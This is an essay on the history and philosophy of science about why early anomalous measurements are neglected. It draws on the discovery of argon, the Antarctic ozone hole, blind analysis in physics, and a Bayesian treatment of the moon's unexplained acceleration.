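# Why early anomalous measurements are ignored, and whether neglect shows they are unimportant

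## What counts as an early anomaly, and what it means to ignore one

An anomaly is an unexpected observation that is hard to explain by accepted theory or the known workings of the instrument. Many anomalies turn out to be faults in a method. A few have led to new elements, new kinds of radiation or new theories, and in some of those cases researchers had the observation for years before anyone followed it up. Early warnings of harm have sometimes been followed up just as late. The discovery of argon gives reasons to distrust two opposite lessons people draw from such delays. Some take long neglect as a sign that there was nothing to explain, while others expect important findings to be neglected at first.

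### The case of argon

Argon makes up nearly one per cent of the air. Henry Cavendish, an English chemist and physicist, probably had a little of it in a glass tube in 1785, but nobody identified it until the 1890s.

Cavendish, in *Experiments on Air* (1785), described what happens when electric sparks pass through air. He trapped a short column of air and extra oxygen above mercury in a bent tube, together with an alkaline solution. The sparks made the nitrogen combine with oxygen, the solution absorbed the product, and the column shrank. He then asked whether nitrogen, which chemists of his day called "phlogisticated air", was a single substance, or whether the name covered "many different substances confounded together by us". To find out, he sparked a sample until it stopped shrinking, added more oxygen, sparked it again and absorbed the oxygen that was left. A small bubble remained.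 He put it at no more than 1/120 of the nitrogen he had started with, and concluded that if air holds a second inert ingredient, there can be no more of it than that. He gave the figure as an upper limit and claimed no discovery. (The limit was slightly too low: 1/120 is 0.83 per cent, and argon is about 1.2 per cent of what chemists then took for atmospheric nitrogen.)

A century later the physicist Lord Rayleigh came upon the same gas by weighing. He wanted very accurate densities for the common gases to test an old idea that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. To get nitrogen, he bubbled air through ammonia and passed it through a red-hot tube, where the oxygen combined with hydrogen from the ammonia. His results agreed with one another, and he thought the work complete. As a precaution, he also tried the older method, in which hot copper removes the oxygen from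 the air. The nitrogen from this method was heavier by one part in a thousand.

In *Density of Nitrogen*, a letter to *Nature* in 1892, Rayleigh described himself as "much puzzled" and asked chemists for suggestions. He had already ruled out the obvious explanations. Leftover oxygen could have made the heavier gas too heavy only if it made up about one per cent of the gas, and his test found none. Stray hydrogen could have made the lighter gas too light, but when he added hydrogen on purpose, the apparatus removed it and the density did not change.

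The better-known figure of half a per cent came later, when Rayleigh set out to make the discrepancy bigger. In the ammonia method only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia; the rest came from the air. If the source of the gas was what mattered, nitrogen taken wholly from ammonia ought to differ more. He replaced the air with pure oxygen, and the difference grew about fivefold. Rayleigh, in *Argon*, a public lecture of 1895, told his audience that one's first instinct is to get rid of a discrepancy, and that experience shows this to be a mistake. He also showed them the weights of gas that filled the same glass globe when he and his colleagues prepared nitrogen in different ways:

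| Source of the nitrogen | Weight in the globe (grams) |
|---|---|
| Air, with hot copper | 2.3103 |
| Air, with hot iron | 2.3100 |
| Air, with ferrous hydrate | 2.3102 |
| Nitric oxide | 2.3001 |
| Nitrous oxide | 2.2990 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified at red heat | 2.2987 |
| Urea | 2.2985 |
| Ammonium nitrite, purified cold | 2.2987 |

The two groups differ by about 11 milligrams on average. Within a group, no two values differ by more than 1.6.

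Rayleigh sent the first of the half-per-cent results to the Royal Society in February 1894, under the title *On an anomaly encountered in determinations of the density of nitrogen gas*. By then he had ruled out leftover oxygen, since it would have had to be a sixth of all the oxygen originally in the air. He had also been tempted to think that some molecules in the lighter gas had split into single atoms. Such atoms should pair up again with time, so he kept a sample for eight months, weighed it again and found no change.

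That left the possibility that the nitrogen of the air contained something heavier. Rayleigh asked his colleague, the chemist James Dewar, what evidence showed that atmospheric nitrogen was all of one kind. Dewar doubted that anyone had done significant work on the question since Cavendish, and sent him to Cavendish's 1785 paper. Rayleigh was surprised to find that Cavendish had asked the same question, as sharply as he could have put it himself. He and the chemist William Ramsay then isolated the gas, both by Cavendish's spark method and by absorbing the nitrogen in red-hot magnesium. They made a preliminary announcement at Oxford in 1894, and their paper *Argon, a New Constituent of the Atmosphere* (1895) gave the full account.

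### Anomalies, warnings and normal science

Whether an observation is an anomaly depends on what people expect. The difference that Rayleigh reported in 1892 was clearly an anomaly, because he expected two methods to agree, they did not, and he could find no fault in either. Cavendish's bubble is harder to classify, because he had allowed for the possibility that some of the gas would not combine, and a remnant that small might have been a flaw in the experiment. Lightman and Gingerich (1992), in *When do anomalies begin?*, similarly define an anomaly as an observed fact that existing ideas can hardly explain. They use "retrorecognition" for cases in which scientists see the difficulty only after a new theory has resolved it. An anomaly is therefore "early" if someone observed it before there was an accepted explanation, whether or not the observer was puzzled.

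A warning is a claim, based on an anomaly or an argument, that harm may follow unless someone acts. Rayleigh reported an anomaly in his letter but gave no warning. An engineer who measures an odd vibration in a bridge has also found an anomaly, and she gives a warning if she adds that the bridge may fall unless the city closes it. The difference affects the consequences of delay. Argon was still in the air in 1894, so chemists lost only time by finding it late, but the bridge may fall before anyone acts.

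Scientists leave many anomalies alone on purpose. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used the term "normal science" for the everyday work of extending and refining a theory that a field already accepts. Researchers doing this work solve puzzles on the assumption that the theory is right, so when someone fails to solve one, colleagues blame the person and keep the theory. Some observations always fail to fit, and in Kuhn's view a scientist who stopped to examine every one would seldom get significant work done. He thought there was probably no general rule for which anomalies deserve the effort, but he gave some typical reasons to investigate one: it contradicts something fundamental, stands in the way of a practical use such as calendar-making, or becomes more pressing as techniques improve. Kuhn also argued that only a person who knows precisely what to expect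 can see that something has gone wrong. Rayleigh's case fits this well, since it took years of careful weighing to detect a discrepancy of one part in a thousand.

### Three meanings of "minor"

People who set an anomaly aside tend to call it minor. They may mean that the effect is small, that it poses no problem for the accepted theory, or that it has no important practical or scientific consequences. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

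The size of a discrepancy means little until one compares it with the error of measurement. In much laboratory work a difference of 0.1 per cent is small enough to ignore, but Rayleigh could not ignore it, because repeated weighings by the same method agreed far more closely than that. In his letter he conceded that the difference was small in itself but insisted that it lay entirely outside the errors of experiment.

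Scientists can also keep a theory despite a large discrepancy. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* gives the example of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, which shifts slowly. For sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted shift was only half of the observed one. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mathematics used to apply Newton's law was wrong and that the law itself could stand.

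Argon was nearly the reverse, since a small difference in weight caused trouble for theory. Its atomic weight was measured at about 40, close to potassium at 39.1 and calcium at 40.0, and the periodic table had no gap there. Rayleigh and Ramsay wrote that if argon was a single element, there was reason to doubt whether the table was complete. The problem would go away if the gas was instead a three-atom form of nitrogen. Most of the chemists Rayleigh consulted expected such a molecule to be explosive or otherwise unstable, but Dmitri Mendeleev, the table's chief architect, thought it would be exceptionally stable. The table eventually gained a column of unreactive gases and kept its structure, so the damage to theory was less than it had seemed in 1895.

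An anomaly can have large consequences even when it poses little threat to accepted theory. X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895, broke no accepted law, as Kuhn pointed out; physicists already knew of visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation. Yet after the discovery, laboratories had to shield familiar equipment with lead, and researchers had to repeat finished work because they had not controlled for the rays. An anomaly's consequences can also change with time. Manufacturers later used argon to fill light bulbs and the space between window panes, but nobody had any such use for it in 1785. The notes to a modern edition of Rayleigh's lecture defend Cavendish on similar grounds, arguing that it made no sense to study the minor components of air before chemists understood the major ones. That is a fair defence of his decision, but it does not show that the bubble was unimportant.

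### Five kinds of neglect

An anomaly or warning is neglected when nobody visibly tries to check, explain or rebut it. We say "visibly" because outsiders see only some of the responses. For example, several people answered Rayleigh's 1892 letter privately, mostly to suggest split molecules as the explanation, and a historian who counted only printed replies would miss them.

An observation can be missed or neglected at several stages. Sometimes nobody notices it. Kuhn describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them in the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people nearly always named the false cards as normal ones, without hesitation. Even at forty times the exposure they needed for ordinary cards, more than a tenth of the false ones were not identified correctly. X-rays must have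 gone unnoticed in a similar way, since many European laboratories were running the kind of tube that produces them before Röntgen saw his screen glow. Rayleigh would have noticed nothing if he had stopped after his first method.

In other cases a person notices the anomaly and discards it. At least one investigator saw the same glow before Röntgen and attached no importance to it. Rayleigh admitted in his lecture that he at first regarded his own discrepancy "only with disgust and impatience", and a busier man might have published only the result from the method he preferred.

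Even after publication, a report may go unread, or people may read it and not respond. Neither case leaves a reply, so the two look alike from outside, but only a report that was read can have been judged unimportant. Competent readers who did nothing may have made that judgment, or they may have lacked time, tools or interest. Cavendish's report of a residue seems to have been read and left unanswered. Chemists knew the paper for its main result, and a century later Dewar could direct Rayleigh to it from memory.

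Finally, someone may dismiss the anomaly. Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of his day, at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax. Rayleigh read in a technical journal that argon was merely nitrous oxide, although he could see no resemblance between the two gases except in density. A dismissal counts as neglect only when it comes without a check or a serious argument. A critic who repeats the measurement and finds a leak has responded properly to the anomaly, even if the answer is unwelcome. One dismissal also doesn't amount to neglect by a whole field, since other physicists took up X-rays at once despite Kelvin's reaction.

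### Bayes' rule in odds form

How much neglect reveals is a question about evidence, and there is a standard rule for such questions. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a claim are its odds before we consider the new evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

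Suppose that one car in twenty has a brake fault, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 19. A dashboard warning light comes on in 90 per cent of cars with a fault and in 10 per cent of cars without one. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so when the light comes on, the odds of a fault rise to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32 per cent. The driver should have the brakes checked, even though they are still more likely than not to be fine.

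The rule also works when the light stays off. This happens in 10 per cent of faulty cars and 90 per cent of sound ones, so the ratio is 1/9 and the odds of a fault fall to 1 to 171, a probability of about 0.6 per cent. If the bulb has blown, the light stays off whether or not the brakes are faulty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds remain at 1 to 19.

Why people neglect anomalies and warnings is a separate question from how far that neglect should lower the odds that the matter is important. The first answer affects the second because the causes of neglect determine the likelihood ratio, which is how likely important findings are to be ignored compared with trivial ones. If both are equally likely to be ignored, neglect should not change the odds.

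Rayleigh and Ramsay had to make this judgement about their own discovery. Before accepting a new gas, they wrote, they had to face "the improbability that a gas surrounding us on all sides" had gone unsuspected for so long. This is an argument from silence, and the silence was weak evidence because those who had weighed nitrogen before Rayleigh had usually taken it from the air with hot copper, so their samples contained argon in the same proportion. Their results would have agreed whether atmospheric nitrogen was one gas or two.

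## How odd readings are set aside before anyone publishes them

Rayleigh published his discrepancy once he had ruled out the obvious faults. Many odd readings are never published, because the people who took them suspect an error and wait for a better reading, or because a computer has already separated them from the main results. The Antarctic ozone hole is the best-known example. Every southern spring, chlorine from industrial gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroys much of the ozone that shields Antarctica from the sun's ultraviolet light. Three British scientists announced the loss in May 1985. NASA, the American space agency, had been measuring ozone from orbit since 1970 but had not yet reported the loss.

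The scientists who processed the data say that NASA's software marked the lowest readings as doubtful but kept them, and that their team was already studying them in the middle of 1984. The usual account blames the software. *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, says the scientists told their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and so missed the low values.

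### What the software did with low readings

Scientists measure the ozone above a place in Dobson units. One unit is enough ozone to form a pure layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. A normal amount is about 300 units, or three millimetres.

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, carried an instrument that mapped total ozone from ultraviolet light scattered back into space by the atmosphere. When ozone is calculated from this light, a small error in the measurement can produce a large error in the result. Programmers reduced this problem by supplying typical cases. Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data at NASA, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the 1984 algorithm used 21 standard profiles. Each profile gave the amount of ozone at different heights, based on earlier measurements from balloons, rockets, satellites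 and the ground, and the totals ranged from 200 to 650 units. The algorithm compared the measured light with the light these profiles would produce and adjusted the ozone total to account for any difference. This method is reliable when the real atmosphere resembles one of the profiles but unreliable far outside their range, so the software flagged such results.

*Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), from the statisticians' newsletter IMS Bulletin, includes a letter in which McPeters defends the lower limit of 180 units. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding errors, transmission errors and instrument effects spoiled a small fraction of them. The team chose 180 because nobody had reported a reliable measurement below that before 1983.

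A limit of this kind tests each reading separately, so it cannot detect a slow decline. Pawan Bhartia told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the data from 1981 contained hints of the hole. By McPeters's account, ozone first fell below 180 units in 1983, so the software had little to flag before then.

### Low readings before 1983

Scientists had doubted low Antarctic readings from the start. A British Antarctic Survey page quotes Gordon Dobson, who designed the standard ground instrument for measuring ozone. In the first monthly telegrams from Halley Bay, a British station in Antarctica, the values for September and October 1956 were about 150 units lower than he expected from readings on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Dobson and his colleagues assumed that the observer had made a large mistake or the instrument was faulty. In November the readings jumped to the expected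 level. They accepted the pattern as real only when it returned a year later. They attributed it to the polar vortex, a belt of winds that isolates the air over the pole and lasts further into spring in the south.

In 1956, Dobson discovered the normal pattern of ozone in the Antarctic spring. Some people have since claimed that he found the ozone hole, which would mean CFCs didn't cause it, but Halley's October value was about 300 Dobson units then and had fallen to 149 by 1996.

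In 1978 Thomas Kleespies, who had recently left graduate school, was working for a contractor that helped NASA reprocess satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Kleespies (2015) recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* that he had to plot where the algorithm had failed. One of about eight types of failure was an ozone value below a limit that he believes was 200 units. These failures were mostly over the Antarctic. When he showed the plot at the weekly team meeting, the senior scientists discussed it for most of an hour without resolving the matter, and he then finished his talk.

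Kleespies's view that the plot is an early sign of ozone destruction over the pole is doubtful. In *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, Solomon describes about twenty years of fairly steady ozone at the British stations before the decline began in the late 1970s, so failures in data from 1970 probably had another cause. Bhartia and McPeters confirm that the early satellite instrument occasionally measured very low ozone over Antarctica, and that nobody could tell at the time whether the values were real. The plot is better evidence that a team can notice a pattern, take it seriously and still leave it unexplained.

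The accounts disagree about how unusual such values were. Bhartia and McPeters write that the satellite record contained Antarctic values of 200 units as far back as 1970. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, writes that there had never been an observation below 200 before 1983. Both could be right if ozone had fallen to 200 and no lower, but Kleespies's plot suggests that the algorithm had produced lower values and rejected them. The disagreement matters because, if values of 200 were already familiar, the anomaly was the downward trend rather than any single reading at that level.

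### From Shanklin's letter to Farman's paper

Jonathan Shanklin, who saw the trend, joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and worked through a backlog of ozone records. In an oral history, Norton's *Jon Shanklin* (1999), he dates his first suspicions to the late 1970s, when he found that recent October values were lower than those of about a decade earlier. His superior, Joseph Farman, already knew about the low values but did not think they meant much. October ozone depended on when the spring warming arrived, which varied from year to year, so he expected a long-term change to show first in autumn, when the readings were steadier. Farman had also seen slight downward trends in the data for a 1977 paper, but he told Norton (1999), in *Joseph Farman*, that he had treated them as noise because the two British stations did not agree. The British group therefore discounted its own low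 readings for several years, with no automatic limit involved.

On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island to report ozone values of around 200 units at Halley and ask whether satellites could confirm them. He also wondered whether the previous year's eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. An official replied in November that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. But Wallops measured ozone with balloons and rockets, and a different centre, Goddard, handled the satellite data. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone at Wallops passed the question on. In a comment under Gavin Schmidt's article, Shanklin said he had also written to the centre that collected ground readings for comparison with the satellites, but got no reply.

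Even the right person at Goddard could not have answered him that autumn. Contamination had damaged the satellite's ultraviolet instruments within a year of launch, and the team did not find a way to correct the total ozone record until around 1983. Computers were slow and there were no digital links, so processing ran almost nine months late. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984. McPeters, in a 1990 letter, dates the work to July, and Schmidt has it starting in August, but the order of events is the same on any of these dates.

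When the October data were finally processed, the staff who checked data quality noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags for low ozone. They first suspected the satellite, which was designed to last one year and was in its fifth when it took the readings. They found no malfunction, so they looked for a measurement from the ground. Halley did not send its data to the international archive, so the only station they could use was the American one at the South Pole, which had a good reputation. It had reported about 300 units when the satellite was measuring less than 180.

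The South Pole figures were wrong because the observers had set their instrument to the wrong wavelengths, and the station's scientists withdrew the data in 1986. Nobody at Goddard knew this in 1984. The team there had a surprising result from an ageing satellite and a normal one from a trusted station. How much that should lower confidence in the satellite depends on how often each kind of instrument fails. The team held off publishing and kept checking. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its new readings directly to NASA, and they agreed with the satellite's. In December the team submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague. Its title referred to "anomalously small ozone densities" in October 1983 and 1984.

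By then the British group was almost ready to publish. Shanklin had taken a second instrument to Halley in the summer of 1981–82 and run it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. In November 1984 he wrote a draft showing that October ozone had fallen steadily, which persuaded Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner. Their paper, published in *Nature* in May 1985, showed that by 1984 the October ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The satellite map, which Bhartia presented in Prague that August, showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

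About 22 months passed between the satellite's readings of October 1983 and that presentation. By Bhartia and McPeters's dates, the readings were in the processing queue for eight months, the team spent six months checking them, and the finished result was presented at the conference eight months later. Doubts about the readings explain only the six months of checking, about a quarter of the delay.

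### Chubachi's report, and how the popular story began

Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, reported low spring ozone values before either group. He measured ozone at Syowa, a Japanese station in Antarctica, from February 1982 to January 1983, and presented the results at a conference in Greece in 1984. Martin Heimann writes, in another comment on Schmidt's article, that people at the conference told Chubachi to go back and check his calibration.

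Chubachi's printed reports also made the finding easy to miss. The abstract of *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (Chubachi, 1984) highlights a sudden rise, from 240 to 380 units within 34 hours on 28 October 1982, and links it to a warming of the stratosphere. It does not claim that ozone was declining, which a single year of measurements could not have shown. *A Special Ozone Observation at Syowa Station, Antarctica* (Chubachi, 1985) states that only two ozone stations were operating on the continent, Syowa and the South Pole. He seems not to have known about Halley, where almost thirty years of readings could have put his own in context.

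The story of the discarded data began with a television interview. McPeters explains in his letter that the science programme *NOVA* asked one of his colleagues why NASA had not found the hole first. The colleague, who was not directly involved in processing the ozone data at the time, gave a wrong answer. The story changed as it spread. Friedrich Pukelsheim, the statistician who wrote to NASA about it, had heard a version in which modern statistical methods had suppressed the low values.

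Farman was less forgiving than McPeters. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes under Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged about seventy per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. But the team submitted its December abstract five months before Farman's paper came out, which is evidence that someone was looking. Farman conceded in the same interview that NASA had not deleted anything. Because the flagged readings had been kept, the team could recover a map from them after adding profiles for very low ozone, extrapolated from those for 200 and 250 units. Later processing changed the map only slightly.

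### Do scientists ignore anomalies in their own data?

In the early 1990s the psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven responses to data that contradict a theory. A scientist can ignore the data, reject them as an error, or exclude them as something the theory was never meant to cover. She can also hold them in abeyance, hoping an explanation will turn up, or reinterpret them to fit the theory. Finally, she can accept them and either change a minor part of the theory or give it up. Chinn and Brewer found historical examples of all seven.

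Most of the list appears in the ozone case. Dobson at first suspected an error, and Farman separated the October values from those in which he expected to see change. The NASA team of 1978 left its plot in abeyance. Shanklin suggested a volcano, which would have explained the readings without involving CFCs. When researchers accepted the hole, they changed part of their theory by adding reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds, but they kept the idea that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone. Outright indifference is harder to find, at least among the people who took the readings.

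A small study of researchers at work suggests the same. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed two astronomers examining new images of a ring galaxy together (53 minutes) and a physicist checking a computer model of a laser striking a pellet (15 minutes). All three were experienced and were analysing their own data. Two coders independently marked each feature of the data that the scientists mentioned in the transcripts and classed it as expected or anomalous. They then counted how often the scientists came back to each feature.

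The astronomers mentioned 27 features, a third of them anomalous. The physicist mentioned nine, four of them anomalous. The table gives the average number of times the scientists referred to a feature again, separately for when they were looking at the same display and after they had moved on to others.

| | Anomalous features | Expected features |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, same display | 7.4 | 1.7 |
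| Astronomers, later displays | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Physicist, same display | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Physicist, later displays | 7.7 | 5.2 |

Both differences, within a display and across displays, were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the two sessions. *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier report on the same recordings by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, divided the sessions differently and found a smaller gap for the physicist, 3.0 against 1.25. The scientists also proposed an explanation for most of the anomalies, usually within ten remarks, but rarely proposed one for anything they had expected.

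One exchange resembles the 1978 NASA meeting. The astronomers found a large gas cloud in which no stars seemed to be forming. They tried several explanations and agreed that they could not ignore it, then one said "Gloss over it." They moved on, but returned to the cloud repeatedly over the next twenty minutes, proposed four more explanations and considered collecting more data. They did all this even though they distrusted their data and called one telescope "that piece of garbage".

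These results contrast with older experiments in which people, including scientists, tended to look for evidence that confirmed their guesses about abstract puzzles. Trickett and her colleagues suggest that the researchers they filmed had more at stake, since the data were their own and bore on beliefs they had built up over years. But three people who know they are on camera may be unusually conscientious. The coders could count only what someone said aloud, so they missed any oddity that nobody noticed or that someone noticed but didn't mention. The recordings are good evidence that scientists pay attention to anomalies once they have seen them, but they stop long before publication, and an anomaly discussed at length in the office can still be left out of the paper.

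### Results that cluster around published values

Scientists can also remove an anomaly by treating it as an error and correcting it. In the early twentieth century the American physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low. Later values rose gradually towards the modern figure, though one might have expected a single jump. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (Golub 2023) quotes Richard Feynman's explanation that physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, but when they got one closer to his, "they didn't look so hard".

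Researchers can set aside a correct reading without cheating. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 105 and the published value is 100. A laboratory's apparatus has two hidden faults, one that raises the result by 3 and one that lowers it by 3, so the first result is 105. The physicists think it looks too high and search for errors. They find the fault that raises the result, correct it and get 102. This is close enough to the published value to seem reasonable, so they stop searching and never find the second fault. Their correction was justified, but it made the result less accurate.

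In a 2005 review, Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman looked for signs of this in the history of four measurements in nuclear and particle physics. They used chi-squared, which measures how far results lie from an assumed value relative to their stated errors. Chi-squared was about half as large for the previously published averages as for the values accepted in 2005, so the results were closer to what physicists already believed than to the values they later accepted.

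That pattern could also have arisen without bias. Golub points out that the big shifts came at the same time as large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had changed their technique. Laboratories that use the same technique may share its errors and so get results that agree, whatever anyone expects, as the weights of nitrogen did before Rayleigh. Klein and Roodman themselves said that they could not show conclusively that bias had affected the measurements.

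### Blind analysis and its costs

Klein and Roodman recommended blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods before they can see the answer. A group at Irvine in California did this when it measured the force of gravity between masses. The team knew one mass only to within 1 per cent, while someone outside the collaboration kept the exact figure. The physicists could look for errors in the apparatus but could not tell whether a correction had brought them closer to the expected result, so they had no reason to stop looking early.

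The KTeV experiment, which measured a slight difference in how matter and antimatter behave, hid its answer inside the software. The program took the true result, multiplied it by either 1 or −1, and added a secret constant:

displayed result = (1 or −1) × true result + secret constant

The constant hid the size of the answer, and the unknown sign hid whether a correction had raised or lowered it. But the sign had to be revealed early, because the team could not assess some sources of error without knowing the direction of their effects.

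Golub thinks the drawbacks of blinding outweigh a benefit that nobody has clearly demonstrated. Blinding makes hidden errors harder to trace, and concealing the data where researchers expect a signal also conceals anything unexpected there. He borrows an example from Klein and Roodman's own review. Physicists were looking for a rare decay of the pion, a short-lived particle. An earlier experiment had reported that it happened at most about once in a million decays, so they concentrated on removing background events. Then they heard that a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had found the decay at about one in ten thousand. One of them changed the timing of the events they were selecting and found the signal, which they could have seen on the first day.

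Golub presents this as a failure of blinding, but the team had also relied on a published limit that was about a hundred times too low, so it is at least as good an example of the problem that blinding is supposed to solve. Klein and Roodman also stress that researchers doing a blind analysis can still investigate anything strange after they uncover the answer, provided they say which steps they took after that point.

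Blinding does not help when the rules exclude the anomaly. NASA's programmers chose their ozone limits before the hole existed, so hopes about the result cannot have influenced them, but the software still set aside the readings that showed the hole. The team discovered it because someone was monitoring the number of flags. A blind experiment likewise needs to record how much data its rules reject and investigate when that amount changes.

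## Why one contrary measurement rarely changes belief in a trusted theory

Scientists can accept that an anomaly is real and still keep the theory it contradicts. In the 1850s astronomers found that Newton's theory of gravity, as they applied it, explained only about half of a slow change in the moon's motion. Few of them doubted the theory, and they were right to keep it, because most of the missing half came from the slowing of the Earth's rotation. A short calculation shows why the failed prediction did the theory so little harm but made it very likely that astronomers had overlooked something else.

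### The moon's missing acceleration

In 1695 Edmond Halley compared eclipses from different centuries and suspected that the moon was speeding up. Richard Dunthorne estimated the acceleration in 1749, using Babylonian and medieval Arab records. After a century, the moon was about 10 arcseconds (1/360 of a degree) ahead of where it would have been at a steady speed. The lead grows with the square of the time, so after twenty centuries it is about a degree.

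The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained the effect in 1787. The other planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular. This weakens the sun's average disturbing force on the moon, so the Earth holds the moon a little more tightly and the moon moves faster. Two later calculations based on the same mechanism gave 10.58 and 10.78 arcseconds, close to the observed value.

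Krajnović (2020), in *John Couch Adams*, describes how this agreement ended. In 1853 the English astronomer John Couch Adams noticed that one of those calculations treated the shape of the Earth's orbit as fixed at a step where it should have been changing. Correcting the mistake lowered the result to 5.70 arcseconds. Adams did not explain the remaining difference from the observations, and his paper got little reaction at first. In 1859 his French colleague Charles-Eugène Delaunay confirmed the result and, with extra terms, raised it to 6.11. Urbain Le Verrier, the leading French astronomer of the day, replied that the calculation had to be wrong because it disagreed with the observations, but nobody could find a mistake in it.

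Le Verrier could blame the algebra because a prediction seldom follows from a theory alone. To work out where the moon stood during a Babylonian eclipse, astronomers needed Newton's laws, correct algebra, a reliable record of the eclipse and a clock. Their clock was the rotating Earth, so they also had to assume that the length of the day had not changed. Assumptions like these are called auxiliary hypotheses. When a prediction fails, the failure shows only that the theory and its auxiliary hypotheses cannot all be true.

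The French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that physicists learn from a contrary experiment that there is "at least one error" among their propositions, but not where it lies (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). This is called Duhem's problem.

### Dorling's calculation

The philosopher Jon Dorling used Bayes' rule to estimate how much Adams's result should have changed an astronomer's mind. He published his analysis in 1979 and a simpler version in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982). The simpler version uses T for Newtonian theory and H for the auxiliary hypothesis that no other influence, such as tidal friction, changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling guessed that a typical astronomer of the time would have given T a probability of 0.9 and H 0.6, and he treated the two as independent.

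T and H can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. For each one, we need the probability of the acceleration that astronomers observed. If both are true, that probability is zero, because together they predict only half the observed acceleration. If H is false, some unknown influence is at work. Dorling estimated a 1 in 20 chance that its effect would have the right direction and roughly the right size, whether or not Newton was right.

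The remaining case is that H is true and Newton was wrong, so that a rival theory has to produce the effect unaided. Dorling estimated that only about 1/50 of the probability an astronomer gave to rival theories belonged to ones that would speed up the moon in this way. Even those had only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the size right. The factor of 1/20 therefore applies to every combination that can produce the observation, and we can drop it and compare relative probabilities:

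| Combination | Prior | Relative probability of the observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, H true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, H false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| T false, H true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| T false, H false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. To get the new probability of T, we divide the products of the rows where T is true by this total:

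new probability of T = 0.36 / 0.4012 = 0.897

new probability of H = 0.0012 / 0.4012 = 0.003

The astronomer's confidence in Newton's theory (T) hardly changes, because the observation is nearly as probable if T is true as if it is false (0.400 against 0.412). But H goes from more likely than not to almost certainly false, because the observation is 500 times less probable if H is true than if it is false.

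### Why the rival theories matter

T keeps most of its probability even when it starts out less probable than H. Dorling checked this by swapping the priors, giving T 0.6 and H 0.9. The four products become 0, 0.06, 0.0072 and 0.04, which add up to 0.1072. T falls only from 0.6 to 0.56, while H falls from 0.9 to 0.067.

One contrary measurement barely lowers belief in T because most of T's rivals fail to predict the measurement too. Dorling based his 1/50 on the physics of the time. Most serious rivals to Newton used equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, which produce no steady speeding-up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel do produce one, but Laplace had shown that it would be far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

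We can see how much this matters by supposing instead that every rival predicted the observed acceleration. The 1/50 in the table then becomes 1:

| Starting probabilities | If 1/50 of rivals produce the effect | If all rivals produce it |
|---|---|---|
| T 0.9, H 0.6 | T 0.897, H 0.003 | T 0.78, H 0.13 |
| T 0.6, H 0.9 | T 0.56, H 0.067 | T 0.13, H 0.78 |

In the last column, whichever hypothesis started out more probable keeps more of its probability. Dorling thought this was usual in the social sciences, where a plausible rival can often explain the awkward result immediately. His example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose instead, and because other theories could easily explain the rise, Marx's theory became much less probable.

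### What the anomaly pointed to

An astronomer who accepted Dorling's figures should have kept Newton's theory and started looking for whatever was disturbing the Earth's rotation. In 1863 the astronomer Peter Andreas Hansen suggested that the day had changed by about 0.012 seconds in 2,000 years. Delaunay and the American William Ferrel independently worked out how the tides could cause such a change. The moon raises tides in the oceans, and their friction slows the Earth's rotation. As the days get longer, the moon travels further in each one, so it seems to speed up when astronomers measure time by the Earth's rotation.

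Modern measurements confirm that the day is getting longer. In *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016) used records of eclipses going back to 720 BC, and later sightings of the moon passing in front of stars, to calculate that the day lengthens by an average of 1.8 milliseconds a century. Tidal friction alone should lengthen it by 2.3 milliseconds a century, so something else must be speeding the Earth up slightly.

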